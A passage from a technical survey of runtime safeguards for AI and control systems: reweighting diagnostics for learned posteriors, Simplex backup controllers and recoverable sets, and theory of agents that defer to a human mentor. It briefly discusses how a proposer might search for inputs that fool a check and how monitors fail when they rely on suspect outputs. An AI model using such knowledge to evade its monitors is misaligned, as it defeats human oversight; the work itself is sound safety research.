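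That standard is loose for a guardrail. As a rule of thumb, they call an approximation good if its distribution for each parameter overlaps the reference by at least 80% on average. Two distributions that overlap by 80% can differ by up to 20 percentage points on the probability of an event, but the insulin program has a limit of 1%.

When Li and colleagues varied the strictness of the input test, using levels from 0.01 to 0.5, the typical accuracy of the accepted draws changed only slightly. For high-stakes uses, they suggest applying reweighting to every data set, regardless of the input test's result. In their experiments, reweighting took between about 0.05 and 2 seconds per data set, which is a short delay before a decision such as an insulin dose.

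### Black-hole mergers

Astronomers use a similar sequence to analyse gravitational waves, the ripples in space that detectors pick up when two black holes merge. From a short, noisy signal they infer 15 quantities, including the masses, the distance and the position in the sky. In *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, Dax, Green and colleagues (2022) trained a network called DINGO on simulated signals, took 100,000 draws from it for each event and reweighted them.

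The diagnostic is the sample efficiency, which is the effective sample size divided by the number of draws. Over 42 events, the median efficiency was 10.9% with one model of the waves and 4.4% with another that takes longer to simulate. With 100,000 draws, an efficiency of 10.9% gives about 10,900 effective draws, enough to estimate a 1% probability with a relative error of about 10%. At an efficiency of 0.1%, the error would be as large as the probability.

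For one event, the network's distribution for a mass parameter differed from a reference MCMC run by 0.053, on a scale where astronomers treat differences up to 0.002 as negligible. Reweighting reduced the largest difference for any parameter to 0.0022.

The events with the lowest efficiency often had known problems. The data for GW200129, which had efficiencies of 0.1% and 0.4% under the two models, contained a burst of detector noise called a glitch, and both models may describe the event's source poorly. GW200322, at 0.1% or less, may have been only a noise fluctuation. When Dax and colleagues ran the method on a glitch with no signal, the efficiency was about 0.001%.

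In another test, they altered random noise until the network returned almost the same posterior as for a real merger. The efficiency was 0.006%, compared with 1.48% for the real signal on the same network. The low efficiency is encouraging for a guardrail whose proposer might search for loopholes, but the attack targeted only the network. A proposer trained against the whole check would look for inputs that also produce well-behaved weights.

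The answer of interest may be right even when efficiency is low, because efficiency reflects errors in all 15 quantities together, and the network's estimates of individual ones were often still accurate. Efficiency can also be high when the draws miss part of the posterior, so Dax and colleagues recommend checking whether the average weight stabilizes as the number of draws grows, which it did not for GW200129.

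They also write that reweighting guarantees that secondary modes are not missed, because the training objective favours covering the whole posterior. *Rapid Multiparameter Gravitational-Wave Tests of General Relativity with Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) states more carefully that the estimates converge as the number of draws increases, provided the network's distribution covers the whole posterior. Even then, a finite sample can miss a mode to which the network gives very little probability.

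Later work suggests that retries are needed more as the data become more informative. *Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers* (Kofler, Dax and colleagues, 2025) reports median efficiencies on simulated signals of 26.9% with one detector, 6.8% with two and 3.3% with three. More detectors narrow the posterior, which makes it harder for a network to match. On 48 real events, the median was 4.2% for the new network and 1.4% for an older design. Most of the gap from the 2022 figure comes from the number of detectors, since the new network reached 11% when restricted to the two detectors used for that figure.

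The effect is stronger in *Accurate and efficient simulation-based inference for massive black-hole binaries with LISA* (2026), which simulates signals for a planned space detector. The efficiency was 50% when the signal was about 87 times the noise level, 12% at 500 times, and 0.05% at 1,000 times. In the last case, 20,000 draws were equivalent to only 10. An insulin network might have similar trouble with a patient who has years of readings instead of two weeks.

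In *Eccentricity constraints disfavor single-single capture in nuclear star clusters*, Gupte, Miller and colleagues (2026) used a full sequence of retries to study 84 mergers. They required at least 3,000 effective draws per event. When reweighting produced fewer, usually because of glitches or low masses, they switched to nested sampling, a slower method that explores regions of increasing likelihood.

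A slower sampler would not have fixed the problem they found with GW190701, an event from an earlier observing run whose data contained a glitch. When they first subtracted a single estimate of the glitch, the result favoured an elongated orbit over a circular one by about 4,800 to 1. When they instead averaged over 100 versions of the glitch to account for uncertainty about it, the ratio dropped to about 2.6 to 1. The difference came from the assumptions about noise, which would have stayed the same if they had run a slower sampler on the first version of the data.

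### When the decision cannot wait

The network of Kofler and colleagues produces its first draws in under five seconds, and the remaining steps, including reweighting, take five to ten minutes on 64 processor cores. For Gupte and colleagues, reweighting took hours and nested sampling took days to weeks per event. In the LISA study, nested sampling took about forty days for the strongest signal. These delays are acceptable in a catalogue of past mergers, but merging neutron stars also give off light, and astronomers need to know where to point their telescopes before it fades. *Real-time gravitational-wave inference for binary neutron stars using machine learning* (Dax, 2024) presents a network that analyses such a merger in one second. Other fast methods take six minutes for the position alone and two hours for the full analysis.

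Li et al. and Dax et al. both suggest using the network's draws without reweighting when time is short. This is sensible for a telescope, since a wrong position mainly wastes observing time. A guardrail should instead reject the query if the retry has not finished by the deadline.

A low average retry time can hide how often retries would miss a deadline. In the decision-model experiment, the retries added only about 2.3 seconds per data set on average. But 4.5% of the data sets needed MCMC, which took about 47 seconds per attempt, and 0.8% still had no accepted posterior afterwards. With a ten-second deadline, the system would have to reject all 4.5%.

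Even with time to spare, a retry is worthwhile only if the likely gain exceeds the cost of waiting. Let *r* be the chance that the retry produces an accepted posterior, *a* the chance that the action then meets the harm limit, *G* the gain from acting instead of falling back, and *d* the cost of the delay. If the accepted posteriors are correct, the system should retry when

$$r\,a\,G > d.$$

In the decision-model experiment, retries resolved 92% of the flagged data sets. If 90% of the resolved actions met the limit, a retry would be worthwhile as long as the loss from the delay was less than 83% of *G*.

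The situation can also change during the retry. The insulin program gets a new glucose reading every five minutes, so a posterior that takes an hour to compute is twelve readings out of date, and a dose based on it may no longer be safe. A one-minute retry before dinner mostly avoids this problem. But a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 1.3 kilometres in the 47 seconds of an MCMC attempt, so its fallback has to be ready before the check fails.

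## Switching to a verified backup controller

When a posterior looks unreliable, the system can hand control to a simple backup controller that engineers have separately shown to be safe, rather than wait for better inference. This design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. It has four parts. The main controller performs well but is unverified, and could be a neural network or a planner that queries a world model. The backup controller has its own safety argument, and in a car it might only brake to a stop. A monitor checks the system's state and the main controller's proposed command, and a switch sends out the command of one controller or the other.

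The main controller can also be a person. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) describe how a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016, during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The backup controller, a ground-collision system with only one manoeuvre, then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

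Engineers need to verify only the backup controller, the monitor and the switch, and this gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex. They also don't have to repeat the work when the main controller changes, which suits a neural network that developers retrain often. But the guarantee covers only the harms that the engineers wrote down. For example, a car that brakes hard to avoid an obstacle may get hit from behind. The F-16 system has a rule against activating during aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could cause an accident.

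### The recoverable set and the switching condition

A system can satisfy every safety constraint now and still be unable to avoid breaking one later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but will. The monitor therefore works with a smaller set of states, the recoverable set *R*. Every state in *R* satisfies the constraints, and if the backup controller takes over anywhere in *R*, the system stays in *R* from then on.

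Let *x* be the current state and *f*(*x*, *u*) the state that follows if the system carries out command *u*. The switching rule is

$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{main}} & \text{if } f(x, u_{\text{main}}) \in R,\\ u_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the system starts in *R*, it never leaves, however bad the main controller is. The rule sends the main controller's command only if the next state lies in *R*, and the backup controller's commands keep the state in *R* by definition. The rule has to test the next state because the backup controller may be unable to keep the system safe once it has left *R*.

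Engineers can calculate *R* in advance, but this becomes intractable for complex systems, and the methods often leave out many recoverable states. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup controller from the proposed next state and check that the system satisfies the constraints until it reaches a small set of states known to be safe, such as standing still for a car or flying in a holding circle for an aeroplane. The simulation becomes more sensitive to noise and modelling errors the further ahead it runs.

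For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, *R* has a simple formula. At speed *v*, with braking *a*, the car stops within *v*²/(2*a*), so at 20 metres per second and 5 m/s² it needs 40 metres. If inference and checking take a further time *t*, during which the car keeps its speed, the distance *d* to the obstacle must satisfy

$$d - vt \ge \frac{v^2}{2a}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad d \ge vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

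With *t* at half a second, the car covers 10 metres before it can react, so the switch must come at 50 metres. If the main controller could accelerate at 3 m/s² during that half second, the car would reach 21.5 m/s and need about 56.6 metres in total to stop. The switching distance has to allow for the worst case if the monitor has no information about what the main controller will do.

### A failed diagnostic as a trigger

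Suppose the car queries its world model about driving on, and after half a second the diagnostics show that the posterior is unreliable. If the query started 60 metres from the obstacle, the car is now at 50 metres and brakes to a stop with 10 metres to spare. If the query started at 45 metres, the car is now at 35 metres and hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second. The diagnostics were correct both times, but in the second case the car left the recoverable set before they finished.

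A failed diagnostic is therefore a valid trigger only while the state is still recoverable. The monitor has to switch at 50 metres whether or not the diagnostic has finished. A sensible system would switch if the next state falls outside *R* or if the diagnostic fails. The test of *R* provides the guarantee, and the diagnostic can only trigger the switch earlier. A failure that the diagnostic misses cannot cause the collision that *R* rules out, but a false alarm causes an unnecessary stop.

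During a slow MCMC retry, the car would travel much farther than it safely can, so it should usually brake first and run the slower inference once it has stopped.

### Returning control

The simplest rule returns control to the main controller as soon as the switching condition clears, but this can make control flip back and forth. If the car starts braking 50 metres from the obstacle, after a fifth of a second it has slowed to 19 metres per second and is 46.1 metres away. The switching distance at that speed is 45.6 metres, so the main controller regains control for about three hundredths of a second before the backup takes over again.

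The switching rule keeps the state in *R* however often it switches controllers, but Hobbs and colleagues note that abrupt switching can wear out equipment and make the ride unpleasant. Switching can also make a system unstable even when each controller is stable on its own. One remedy is to keep the backup controller active until the system meets a separate release condition. The F-16 system, for example, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

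The condition for returning control to the main controller can be a stricter version of the condition for switching to the backup. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, balanced a pendulum upright and computed an instability index, which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set. The backup controller took over at 1 and gave control back only when the index fell below 0.1. The condition for returning control can also be a minimum time. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, kept a delivery robot's backup controller in charge for at least 12.45 seconds, the longest it had needed to settle in their simulations.

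After a failed diagnostic, the release condition should also require a reliable posterior. Otherwise, a k-hat hovering around its limit of 0.7 would cause the same flipping. The system could wait until k-hat has stayed below 0.5 for several queries in a row.

Another way to avoid abrupt switching is to replace the main controller's command with the closest command that keeps the system safe. This makes the intervention gradual, but it generally takes more computation than a switch and requires the derivatives of the system's equations.

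### Checking the backup plan at run time

Proving a backup controller safe in advance is difficult for systems with nonlinear dynamics. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replaced the proof with a check of each backup plan at run time. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems.)

In each control period, the main controller proposes one command. A backup planner then builds a plan that starts with this command and ends in a situation that stays safe indefinitely. The monitor simulates the new plan and, if it is safe, stores it in place of the old one. Otherwise, the monitor keeps the old plan. The system then carries out the first command of the stored plan.

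Each of the car's plans could be to drive on for half a second and then brake. At 51 metres, this plan needs 50 metres, so the monitor accepts it. Half a second later, the car is at 41 metres and the next step of the stored plan is to brake. A new plan to drive on first would again need 50 metres, so the monitor rejects it. The car carries out the stored plan and stops one metre short.

The proof of safety works by induction. The system starts with a safe plan, the monitor replaces it only with another safe plan, and what remains of a safe plan after its first command is still safe. Neither the main controller nor the backup planner has to be correct. If the planner fails or the check takes too long, the system follows the stored plan. But the monitor must be correct, and Mehmood and colleagues assume an accurate model of the system.

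Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in two simulations. In one, robots started on a circle with a radius of 10 units and crossed to the opposite side, staying at least 1.7 units apart. The researchers cut short the controllers' calculations to produce mistakes. With seven robots, the backup planner produced paths that would have led to a collision at step 11, and the stored plan brought the robots to safety. With 12 robots, the monitor rejected the proposed plan 10 times, but all the robots reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart.

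The monitor can also allow for noise by computing every position the robots might reach, instead of simulating a single future. For seven robots, this took about 1.5 milliseconds with uncertain sensor readings and 2 milliseconds with disturbances to the motion. The calculation is fast because the robots' motion follows simple linear equations.

The other simulation used F-16 aircraft flying towards one another across a large circle. The backup planner used neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which was designed to consider two aircraft at a time. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two aircraft come within 175 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex, with a minimum separation of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, both approaches were safe, but the networks alone caused much larger detours, keeping the aircraft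 5,342 feet apart compared with 1,600 under Black-Box Simplex. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone were unsafe, while Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

The last result leaves a margin of half a foot, and the aircraft check simulated only one future. A small gust or position error could break the 1,500-foot limit, although the standard threshold for a near mid-air collision is 500 feet. The check could also be too slow. A laptop simulated each aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, so one processor handling all 15 could simulate only about seven seconds of flight for each in a two-second control period. A late check would not cause a collision, because the aircraft would follow the stored plan, but the main controller would rarely be used.

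### Tests with learned controllers

Nesti and colleagues ran a neural network and its backup controller on the same chip, but in two isolated virtual machines. One ran the network under Linux. The other contained the backup controller, the monitor and the connections to the sensors and motors, so a crash or cyberattack on the Linux side could not disable them. The monitor also switched to the backup controller if the network's output arrived late, and a system should do the same when a posterior is late.

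When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the backup controller brought it back towards balance and then returned control. The pendulum needed a new command every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 round trips to the network took 3.98 milliseconds. Computing the instability index took less than half a millionth of a second.

The estimated set of recoverable states was an ellipsoid around the balanced position. Nesti and colleagues tested points on its boundary with the model's parameters varied by 5%, and the backup controller recovered from every one. But their monitor tested only the current state, and they acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting and testing the next one. They left out the prediction because computing limits were tight and the ellipsoid was conservative. This caused no failures in their experiments.

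Nesti and colleagues also tested a small rover in a corridor. Its monitor used a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to limit the rover's speed to 1.5 and then 1 metre per second as an obstacle got closer, and finally to stop it. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. A person then had to confirm before the network could drive again. The researchers mention uncertainty estimates and tests for unfamiliar inputs as further possible triggers, but leave them to future work.

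Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot had to stay within 1 metre of its planned path. The backup controller steered towards a point 1 metre ahead on the path, at up to 0.5 metres per second. To estimate the recoverable set, they ran about 1.19 million simulations of this controller from different starting positions on random paths. Within the set they chose, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path. They then shrank the set by 0.05 metres, the farthest the robot can travel in one control period, so that the system could test the current state and still switch in time.

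They tested the design in a more detailed simulator, with one fully trained network and one whose training they had stopped early. The table gives the results on a course with sharp corners.

| | Largest deviation from path (m) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Backup controller alone | 0.539 | 0.490 |
| Fully trained network alone | 1.375 | 0.730 |
| Fully trained network with Simplex | 0.708 | 0.492 |
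| Undertrained network alone | 2.753 | 0.805 |
| Undertrained network with Simplex | 0.936 | 0.500 |

Simplex kept both networks within the 1-metre limit, but both exceeded the 0.681 metres that the analysis had predicted. Jäger and colleagues attribute the figure of 0.936 metres to sharp turns that the random paths did not cover. A set estimated from simulations may not hold in situations they leave out, but here the safety margin was large enough to cover the error. The table also shows that the robot was about as fast with its network as with the backup controller alone, partly because each switch kept the backup controller in charge for at least 12.45 seconds.

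### Backups for perception

A verified brake cannot prevent a collision with an obstacle that the system does not detect. An earlier design, Perception Simplex, therefore pairs a neural network for driving with a simple lidar-based detector. The detector always finds an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle's height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This guarantee determines a maximum speed at which the car can stop in time. If the network misses an obstacle, the detector triggers a full stop.

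This makes the car stop for obstacles that are not in its way. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) let the verified part use the network's estimate of the lane boundaries. The car still brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, but only eases off the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane.

They tested this in a driving simulator by replaying driving commands recorded on an empty road, so the network ignored obstacles. With an obstacle in the car's lane, the network alone crashed in all 10 runs, while both safety designs stopped in time in all 10. With an obstacle in a neighbouring lane, no design crashed, but Perception Simplex completed the route in only one of 10 runs, compared with seven when the car had lane information.

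In a separate simulator, the verified part sent the planner the missed obstacle's location so that the planner could find a way around it. The car completed 29 of 39 runs. All these tests assumed stationary obstacles and working sensors, and the lane tests also assumed correct lane boundaries.

Bansal and colleagues prove a condition for using a network's output in the verified part. The output must not feed into the function that the verified part guards, or come from it. Lane boundaries meet this condition because the obstacle detector does not use them, but the output of an earlier processing step that feeds the obstacle detector does not. If the verified detector also uses that step's output, a fault in the step can corrupt both detectors, whereas otherwise the verified detector still catches the missed obstacle. Suppose a missed obstacle misleads the driving software with probability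 0.9, and the earlier fault corrupts the verified detector with probability 0.5. Using the output then raises the chance of failure when both the earlier step and the obstacle detector are faulty from zero to 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%.

The condition does not rule out errors with a common cause. Lane boundaries and obstacles can come from the same camera and even the same network, as they did in the experiments. If each is wrong 1% of the time, both are wrong in one case in 10,000 when the errors are independent, but in one case in 100 when they always occur together, for example in low sun. Bansal and colleagues' guarantee does not cover these double faults, so its practical value depends on how rare they are.

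### What must not depend on the posterior

The guarantee survives a bad posterior only if the recoverable set, the state estimate and the monitor do not depend on that posterior.

In the insulin example, the backup is to give no more insulin. A dose is recoverable if blood sugar then stays at or above 3 millimoles per litre, even if the person skips dinner. Suppose blood sugar is 12 and medical evidence shows that one unit lowers it by at most 2.5. The largest recoverable dose is (12 − 3)/2.5 = 3.6 units, so the monitor blocks the proposed four. Suppose instead that the monitor takes the insulin sensitivity from a posterior that no longer includes the high-sensitivity hypothesis, and so uses 1.5. It would allow up to six units. If the true figure is 2.5, the four-unit dose would bring blood sugar down to 2, and the backup couldn't prevent this because withholding more insulin doesn't undo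 the dose already given.

The state estimate matters just as much. If a faulty posterior overestimates the car's distance to the obstacle by 15 metres, the car switches at a true distance of 35 metres and hits the obstacle at about 12 metres per second. Hobbs and colleagues describe a worse possibility for the F-16, where a failed navigation unit could make the ground-collision system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore does not activate when it detects such a failure, leaving the aircraft without its protection.

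The monitor can depend on the main controller in less obvious ways. Nesti and colleagues made the rover's side safety zones narrow to avoid needless stops, partly because the network could not command more than 1 metre per second. They then simulated an attack that doubled this limit. The rover finished the course without a safety stop, but the reasoning behind the narrow zones no longer applied. A guardrail has a similar dependence if its monitor uses the suspect posterior to predict the next state. Jäger and colleagues' method avoids this because it needs only the robot's maximum speed.

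The posterior can still safely make the monitor stricter. The insulin monitor could use the higher of the fixed sensitivity limit of 2.5 and the posterior's estimate. A bad posterior could then shrink the permitted dose but never raise it above 3.6 units. Posterior diagnostics can likewise provide extra reasons to switch. Some, such as the Mahalanobis test on learned summaries, rely on the same network as the posterior, so they should not be the only trigger.

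A recoverable set that doesn't depend on the posterior can still be wrong if it comes from the same world model. A stuck MCMC chain gives a wrong posterior but doesn't change the model's equations, so a recoverable set based on worst-case parameters is still valid. If the model is wrong, the posterior and the recoverable set can both be wrong. For example, a model that leaves out ice might give the car's braking as 5 m/s² when the true figure is 2 m/s². The car would switch to the backup controller 50 metres from an obstacle and hit it at over 15 m/s. Planning for ice all year would prevent the collision, but the car would have to switch at 110 metres.

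A backup controller therefore needs trustworthy limits on how the system can behave that don't come from the posterior. Physics and engineering tests can often provide these limits for vehicles and other equipment, but such limits are much harder to find for a software agent with open-ended actions.

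## Handing the decision to a human or other mentor

When engineers can't set the limits that a backup controller needs, the system can turn to a mentor, which is a person or trusted policy that answers the query or acts in the system's place. For the insulin program, the mentor might be a nurse who chooses the dose. A program that asks her about every dose saves her no work, so most of the theory is about whether requests can become rare without allowing harm.

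### Answering only when every hypothesis agrees

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, studied a learner that receives one input at a time and must either answer or reply "I don't know". It sees the correct output, possibly with noise, only after replying "I don't know". A run fails if any answer is off by more than ε, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The number of "I don't know" replies must stay below a fixed bound. An adversary may choose the inputs, so the guarantee holds even if a proposer searches for inputs the learner gets wrong.

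Suppose the insulin program has 1,000 hypotheses, each of which specifies exactly which doses cause a low in which situations. One of them is true, and nothing is random. When the remaining hypotheses all agree about a dose, the program gives their answer. This answer is never wrong, because the true hypothesis is never discarded and so is always among those that agree. When the hypotheses disagree, the program asks the nurse and discards every hypothesis that contradicts her answer. Each request removes at least one hypothesis, because they disagreed, so the program asks at most 999 times, or |*H*| − 1 times for a set *H* of hypotheses.

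The worst case is when each request removes only one hypothesis. If every disagreement splits the survivors in half, about ten requests are enough. Li, Littman and Walsh give the example of a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. Ten patrons can form 1,024 groups, but there are only 90 ways to assign the two roles, so an owner predicting whether a fight will break out has to say "I don't know" at most 89 times.

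Avoiding all mistakes can require many requests for help. Suppose the answer is "true" only when a certain subset of *n* yes-or-no conditions all hold. A learner that is allowed to be wrong can guess "false" when unsure and will make at most *n* + 1 mistakes. One that must never be wrong may need to ask for help on the order of 2 to the power *n*/2 times, which is about a million for 40 conditions.

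*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) analyses the cases in between. Allowing even one mistake can greatly reduce the number of requests. Suppose the insulin program finds out when it is wrong, and asks only when at least 32 of its hypotheses disagree with the majority. Otherwise it goes with the majority. Each request removes at least 32 hypotheses, so the program makes at most 30 requests this way. If the majority turns out to be wrong, at most 31 hypotheses are left, and 30 more requests are enough to find the right one. The total is at most 60 requests instead of 999. For a guardrail, though, the one mistake could be the harm it is meant to prevent.

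### Noise and missing hypotheses

The argument for 999 requests fails if answers are noisy, because one mistaken reply from the nurse can discard the true hypothesis for good. The learner then has to average over many replies. To estimate the probability that a biased coin lands heads to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ, Li, Littman and Walsh need

$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

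requests, each of which reveals one toss. If the coin stands for whether a dose causes a low, an estimate within half a percentage point at 99% confidence takes about 106,000 requests. The formula covers every possible probability, and for one near 1% about 2,600 would do. But that is still 2,600 observed outcomes for one dose in one situation. A model that links situations reduces the number, although noise remains costly. For a linear function of *d* quantities, the bound is *d* requests without noise and grows roughly like *d*³/ε⁴ with it.

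If the true hypothesis is missing, the program still asks at most 999 times and then answers everything, but its answers are no longer guaranteed to be accurate. It detects the problem only if one of the nurse's replies contradicts every surviving hypothesis. For the patient whose liver no longer responds to low blood sugar, every hypothesis wrongly includes a working response. If a large dose is safe under all of them, the program releases it without asking.

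### Asking on the basis of a posterior

When outcomes are random, one observation rarely rules out a hypothesis, so a Bayesian agent lowers its weight instead of discarding it. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed such an agent to seek reward cautiously. It selects world models in order of posterior weight, starting with the highest, until together they hold more than a share β of the posterior. It then picks the plan with the best worst-case expected reward across those models.

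To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors, and computes the reward that this mentor would get in this world. It asks when that reward exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random positive margin, or when its own worst-case reward is zero. The proofs assume that the prior gives some weight to the true environment and to the mentor's true policy, and that actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, the agent's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and its probability of asking tends to zero.

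The probability of a request tends to zero, but Cohen and Hutter do not prove how quickly, and requests may never stop. For example, if the agent asked with probability 1/*t* at step *t*, the expected number of requests would grow without bound, though it would be only about 14 after a million steps.

The safety theorem concerns an event *E* that has never happened. Let μ_E be a world model that matches the true environment until *E* happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Until then, no data can distinguish it from the truth, so the ratio of their posterior weights stays constant. If μ_E is among the models that the agent keeps, any plan that would cause *E* immediately has a worst-case reward of zero, and the agent either chooses another plan or asks. With *w*(μ_E) as the prior weight of this model,

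$$P(\text{the agent causes } E \text{ before it has ever happened}) \;\le\; \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

Nobody has to describe *E* in advance, but a program must be able to recognise it within the computing limits that define the set of world models. If *w*(μ_E) is one in a million, keeping the probability below 1% requires a set of models that together hold all but a hundred-millionth of the posterior. An approximate posterior made of 2,000 draws would usually not contain μ_E. The guarantee also ends once *E* has happened, so it doesn't cover the agent repeating *E* after the mentor has caused it even once.

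*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that imitates a mentor and receives no reward. The agent keeps a posterior over models of how the mentor chooses actions. It considers every model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models at least as probable, itself included. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any of these models assigns. Suppose the mentor is a nurse, and one model assigns 60% to the nurse giving four units and 40% to three, while another assigns 50% to four, 30% to three and 20% to two. The lowest values are 50% for four units, 30% for three and 0 for two. The agent therefore gives four units 50% of the time and three units 30% of the time, and it asks the nurse the remaining 20% of the time.

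If θₜ is the probability of asking at step *t*, *A* the set of actions and *w* the prior weight of the mentor's true policy, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\right] \;\le\; |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

The sum is finite, so asking must become rare. With probability at least 1 − α/*w*, the true policy stays among the models the agent takes seriously at every step. This assumes that the true policy is in the agent's set, and developers have to guess *w* to choose a small enough α.

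Cohen and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. With 531,441 possible models of the agent and α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client left. Most steps required no recommendation, and the imitator asked about roughly 4% of the recommendations it had to make. The theorem guarantees far less. If all models start with equal weight, its bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which would allow the imitator to ask at each of the first 10⁵⁰ steps. The toy example shows that the method can do much better than its bound, at least when the true policy is one of the candidates.

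They also bound the probability of any bad event under the imitator in terms of its probability under the mentor. This bound goes to zero as the mentor's probability does, but only logarithmically. With the travel agent's settings, it would not limit the imitator's probability of causing an event that the mentor causes once in a trillion years.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, April 2026) simplified the pessimistic agent and proved a rate. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −*L*. After a long run of good rewards, the agent could therefore lose far more than it could gain by trying something new. Suppose *L* is 1,000 and familiar actions bring 0.9. A new plan brings 1 unless, with probability *p*, it leads to −1,000 forever, so its value is 1 − 1,001*p*. The agent prefers the familiar action once *p* exceeds about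 0.01%. If every available plan carries a risk above about 0.2%, the best value falls below −1 and the agent yields to a mentor for that step.

The agent also hands control to a mentor at random, so that it can learn from its mentors. At step *t* it does this with probability *t* to the power −1/3, and the mentor then acts for ln *t*/(6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor for future rewards. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent does about as well as its best mentor from all but about *T* to the power 2/3 of the first *T* steps, and that its own reward-seeking policy never triggers a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has done so.

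The rate is slow in practice. At its millionth step, with γ at 0.99, the agent acts alone for about 100 steps between hand-overs that last about 230 steps, so the mentor is in charge roughly 70% of the time. That share falls to 10% only after about 50 billion steps.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

All three of these agents need an exact posterior. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replaced it with a measure of distance between situations. Let μₜ(*x*, *y*) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step *t* when the agent takes action *y* in situation *x*, and let π(*x*) be the mentor's action there. They assume "local generalization",

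$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi(x'))\big| \;\le\; L\,\|x-x'\|,$$

so the mentor's action for a similar situation *x*′ is nearly as safe in *x* as the mentor's action for *x* itself. The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the mentor's probability of getting through all *T* steps without catastrophe minus its own.

Their negative theorem states that if the number of requests grows more slowly than *T*, the worst-case expected regret tends to 1. In the worst case, the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe, even if it knows all the situations in advance.

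To see why, suppose an agent takes a million steps, with situations spread evenly between 0 and 1, and *L* is 1. Suppose also that the range is divided into 10,000 sections, and that in each section one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries an average risk of one in 40,000. A request for help in one section reveals nothing about the others, so with 1,000 requests the agent has no information about at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrongly in about half of them. It therefore takes the wrong action on about 450,000 steps, and its chance of surviving them all is less than one in 50,000.

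Requests can become rare if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The usual measure is the VC dimension *d*, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of two actions. The situations must also be "σ-smooth", which means that no set of them is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. (If an adversary picks each situation exactly, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure.) For situations described by *n* numbers, Plaut, Zhu and Russell give an algorithm with

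$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] = O\!\left(\frac{dL}{\sigma}\,T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}}\log T\right),$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{requests}] = O\!\left(T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}}\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\log T + D^n\right)\right),$$

where *D* is the largest distance between any two situations that occur. Both the total regret and the share of steps with a request therefore tend to zero as *T* grows.

The algorithm uses a standard learning method to predict the mentor's action, and sometimes asks the mentor at random to improve its predictions. It also asks whenever the mentor has not already answered with the predicted action in a situation within a set distance *r* of the current one. The learning method limits how often the agent differs from the mentor, and the distance rule limits the added risk to *Lr* each time they differ. If they differ at most *R* times, the total added risk is at most *LrR*.

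*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this to agents whose actions permanently change which situations they meet. Such an agent can't succeed in general without help, because if one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, it can't know which to take. With a mentor and the same kinds of assumption, both the reward lost relative to the mentor and the number of requests grow at most like *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), ignoring constants and logarithms. The loss includes reward the agent misses because its earlier actions left it in a bad state, even if it acts as well as possible from there.

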